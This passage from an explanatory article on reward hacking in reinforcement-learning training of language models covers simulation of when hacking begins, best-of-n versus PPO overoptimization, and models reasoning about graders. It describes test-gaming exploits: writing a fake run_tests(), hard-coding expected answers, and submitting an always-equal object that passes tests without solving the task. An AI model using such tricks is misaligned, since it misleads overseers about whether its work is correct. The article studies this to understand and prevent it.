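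The lexical bias on health questions provides a rough check on the step size assumed earlier. With bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, its frequency rose from 20 to 60 percent in 29, 18 and 20 steps. The formula predicts 27, 17 and 8 steps. The first two predictions are close, although the measured frequencies cover only the highest-scoring answers, which probably contain the feature more often than others. The third may differ because advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Once the bonus causes most of the variation in scores, doubling it roughly doubles the standard deviation, so the advantages barely change.

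Real judges have flaws that nobody planted. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies against ordinary judges and checked the results with three stronger ones. Using better judges in training greatly reduced exploitation but did not end it. Even strong judges preferred the trained model when they followed the rubric, but preferred the original model when they judged without it. Gaps in the rubric can therefore matter as much as mistakes in applying it.

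### Predicting the onset before training

If starting frequency, reward and competition determine when hacking takes off, we should be able to simulate a training run before starting it. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) did this for coding tasks. In most of its runs, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but didn't show the function. A model could therefore write its own version that accepted a wrong program. In a second setting, a model could earn the reward by hard-coding the answers to the visible examples. *SimHack* defines onset as the first step at which at least half the rollouts hack.

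SimHack doesn't simulate the network's parameters. It works with the probabilities of three outcomes for each problem:

1. Sample the starting model's answers to estimate how often it solves each problem, hacks it or does neither.
2. Draw simulated rollouts from these probabilities, in the order and number that the planned run would use.
3. Compare the rewards within each problem, as GRPO does, and shift the probabilities accordingly. Outcomes on one problem also shift the probabilities for others.
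4. Repeat until the end of the run, and simulate the whole run many times to get a distribution of onsets.

Deng and colleagues estimated the size of the shifts from ten real runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then used SimHack to predict onset under eight training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model, and compared the predictions with ten real runs of each recipe. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 percent on average, compared with 23.5 percent when they used five real runs of each recipe to predict the other five. SimHack's ranking of the recipes had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual ranking. One recipe had zero error under both methods, probably because its runs rarely reached onset, in which case the rules record the final step. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9 percent.

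A higher initial hacking rate did not always mean an earlier onset. The policy's ability to solve the problems honestly probably matters too, as in the "silver" experiment. With more rollouts per problem, hacking took off at an earlier step. If a model hacks 2 percent of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has a 28 percent chance of containing at least one hack, and a group of 64 has a 73 percent chance. But the larger groups also used up to four times as many rollouts per step, so hacking did not necessarily take off after fewer total rollouts.

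Training on easy problems first also led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates difficult problems late in the run, when correct solutions are rare and compete little with the hacks. They used the simulator to choose four alternative orders. In real training, hacking began 96.6 percent later on average with these than with four standard orders.

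Predicting an increase in lists or confident tone would be harder, because in these experiments the researchers knew the loophole, a program could detect the hack, and the simulator learned from runs on the same pool of problems. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) applies the idea to language-model judges and tries to predict which of their published weaknesses a policy will exploit, but this still requires someone to identify the weaknesses first.

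### Selection without token-level credit

Several of the experiments above used best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. This method gives no credit to any token and, as Lambert points out, doesn't change the model.

If the score depended only on the feature in the numerical run, best-of-16 would return an answer with the feature 56 percent of the time, because all 16 answers would lack it 44 percent of the time. With ordinary variation in the rest of the answer (a standard deviation of 1), the figure falls to about 11 percent. Even best-of-1,000 would return an answer with the feature only about 19 percent of the time. Training raised the feature's frequency above 90 percent within 80 steps, because each update started from the policy that the last one had produced, while best-of-n applies the preference only once.

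Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared best-of-n with PPO in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and measured the gold score. Under both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. Bad credit assignment can't explain the fall under best-of-n, because that method picks among whole answers and assigns no credit to individual tokens.

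They found that these formulas fit the gold score, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and the constants α and β differ between the methods:

- best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)
- PPO: d · (α − β · log d)

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (Gao et al., 2022) compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which selects among complete responses without updating the model. Both methods optimized against a smaller reward model, while a larger "gold" reward model stood in for human raters. PPO diverged much further from the initial model for the same gain, but the two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal scores from the smaller reward model. In that comparison, PPO's gold score initially rose less but later reached a higher peak. This is evidence against the idea that PPO's token-level updates are what make a flawed reward exploitable. However,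 the experiment used GPT-3 models, and it would miss any bias that the gold model shared with the smaller ones.

Best-of-n can produce a KL divergence from the starting model of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. Earlier papers treated this as the exact value, but *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that later proofs showed it to be an upper bound. The limit is 1.8 for 16 answers and about 10 for 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried. The 100-token example in the first section had a divergence of about 25, which would require selecting from roughly 200 billion answers to each question. In theory, best-of-n approaches the ideal KL-limited policy as n grows, but in practice only repeated updates can make a model commonly write what it almost never wrote at the start.

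### Long sequences and reasoning about the grader

This account works best for features that take one choice, or a few choices that each raise the score. Padding fits because every extra sentence can earn a little reward. But suppose an exploit needs ten particular choices, each with a probability of 10 percent, and earns nothing unless all ten are made. It would appear in one answer in ten billion, so training would almost certainly never reinforce it.

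EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that hacks can be hard to elicit even when many exist. The researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, but Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one problem to another. Asking for hacks sped up learning a lot without changing the reward, presumably because it made the first hacks more common.

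A model that reasons in writing before it answers may also construct sequences that random variation would hardly ever produce. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied this with programming tasks whose tests had three known loopholes. At intervals during GRPO training, they asked the model whether a given program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how the model might exploit the tests. Two other language models rated the answers. In the main 14-billion-parameter model, the ratings for these three questions rose in that order, all before hacking became frequent. The ratings also helped predict later hacking while the hacking rate was still low.

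In one example, the model submitted an object that evaluates as equal to anything it is compared with. At step 40, the model treated this as a real solution in its reasoning. This fits the simple account, in which training reinforces whatever scores well. At step 140, however, the model wrote that the object did not solve the problem but would pass the tests.

A model's ability to describe a flaw doesn't prove that the description drives its behaviour. Beigi and colleagues found more direct evidence by removing the patterns of internal activity associated with high ratings. Hacking became less frequent, while coding accuracy stayed largely the same. When the researchers blocked some loopholes, the model moved to others, much as pressure may shift to another feature under a length penalty. When they switched to a reward based on the complete tests, open hacking subsided, but the model could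 still describe the exploits, and hacking quickly returned when the flawed reward did. For such a model, a low hacking rate at the start of a run would poorly predict how soon hacking will take over.
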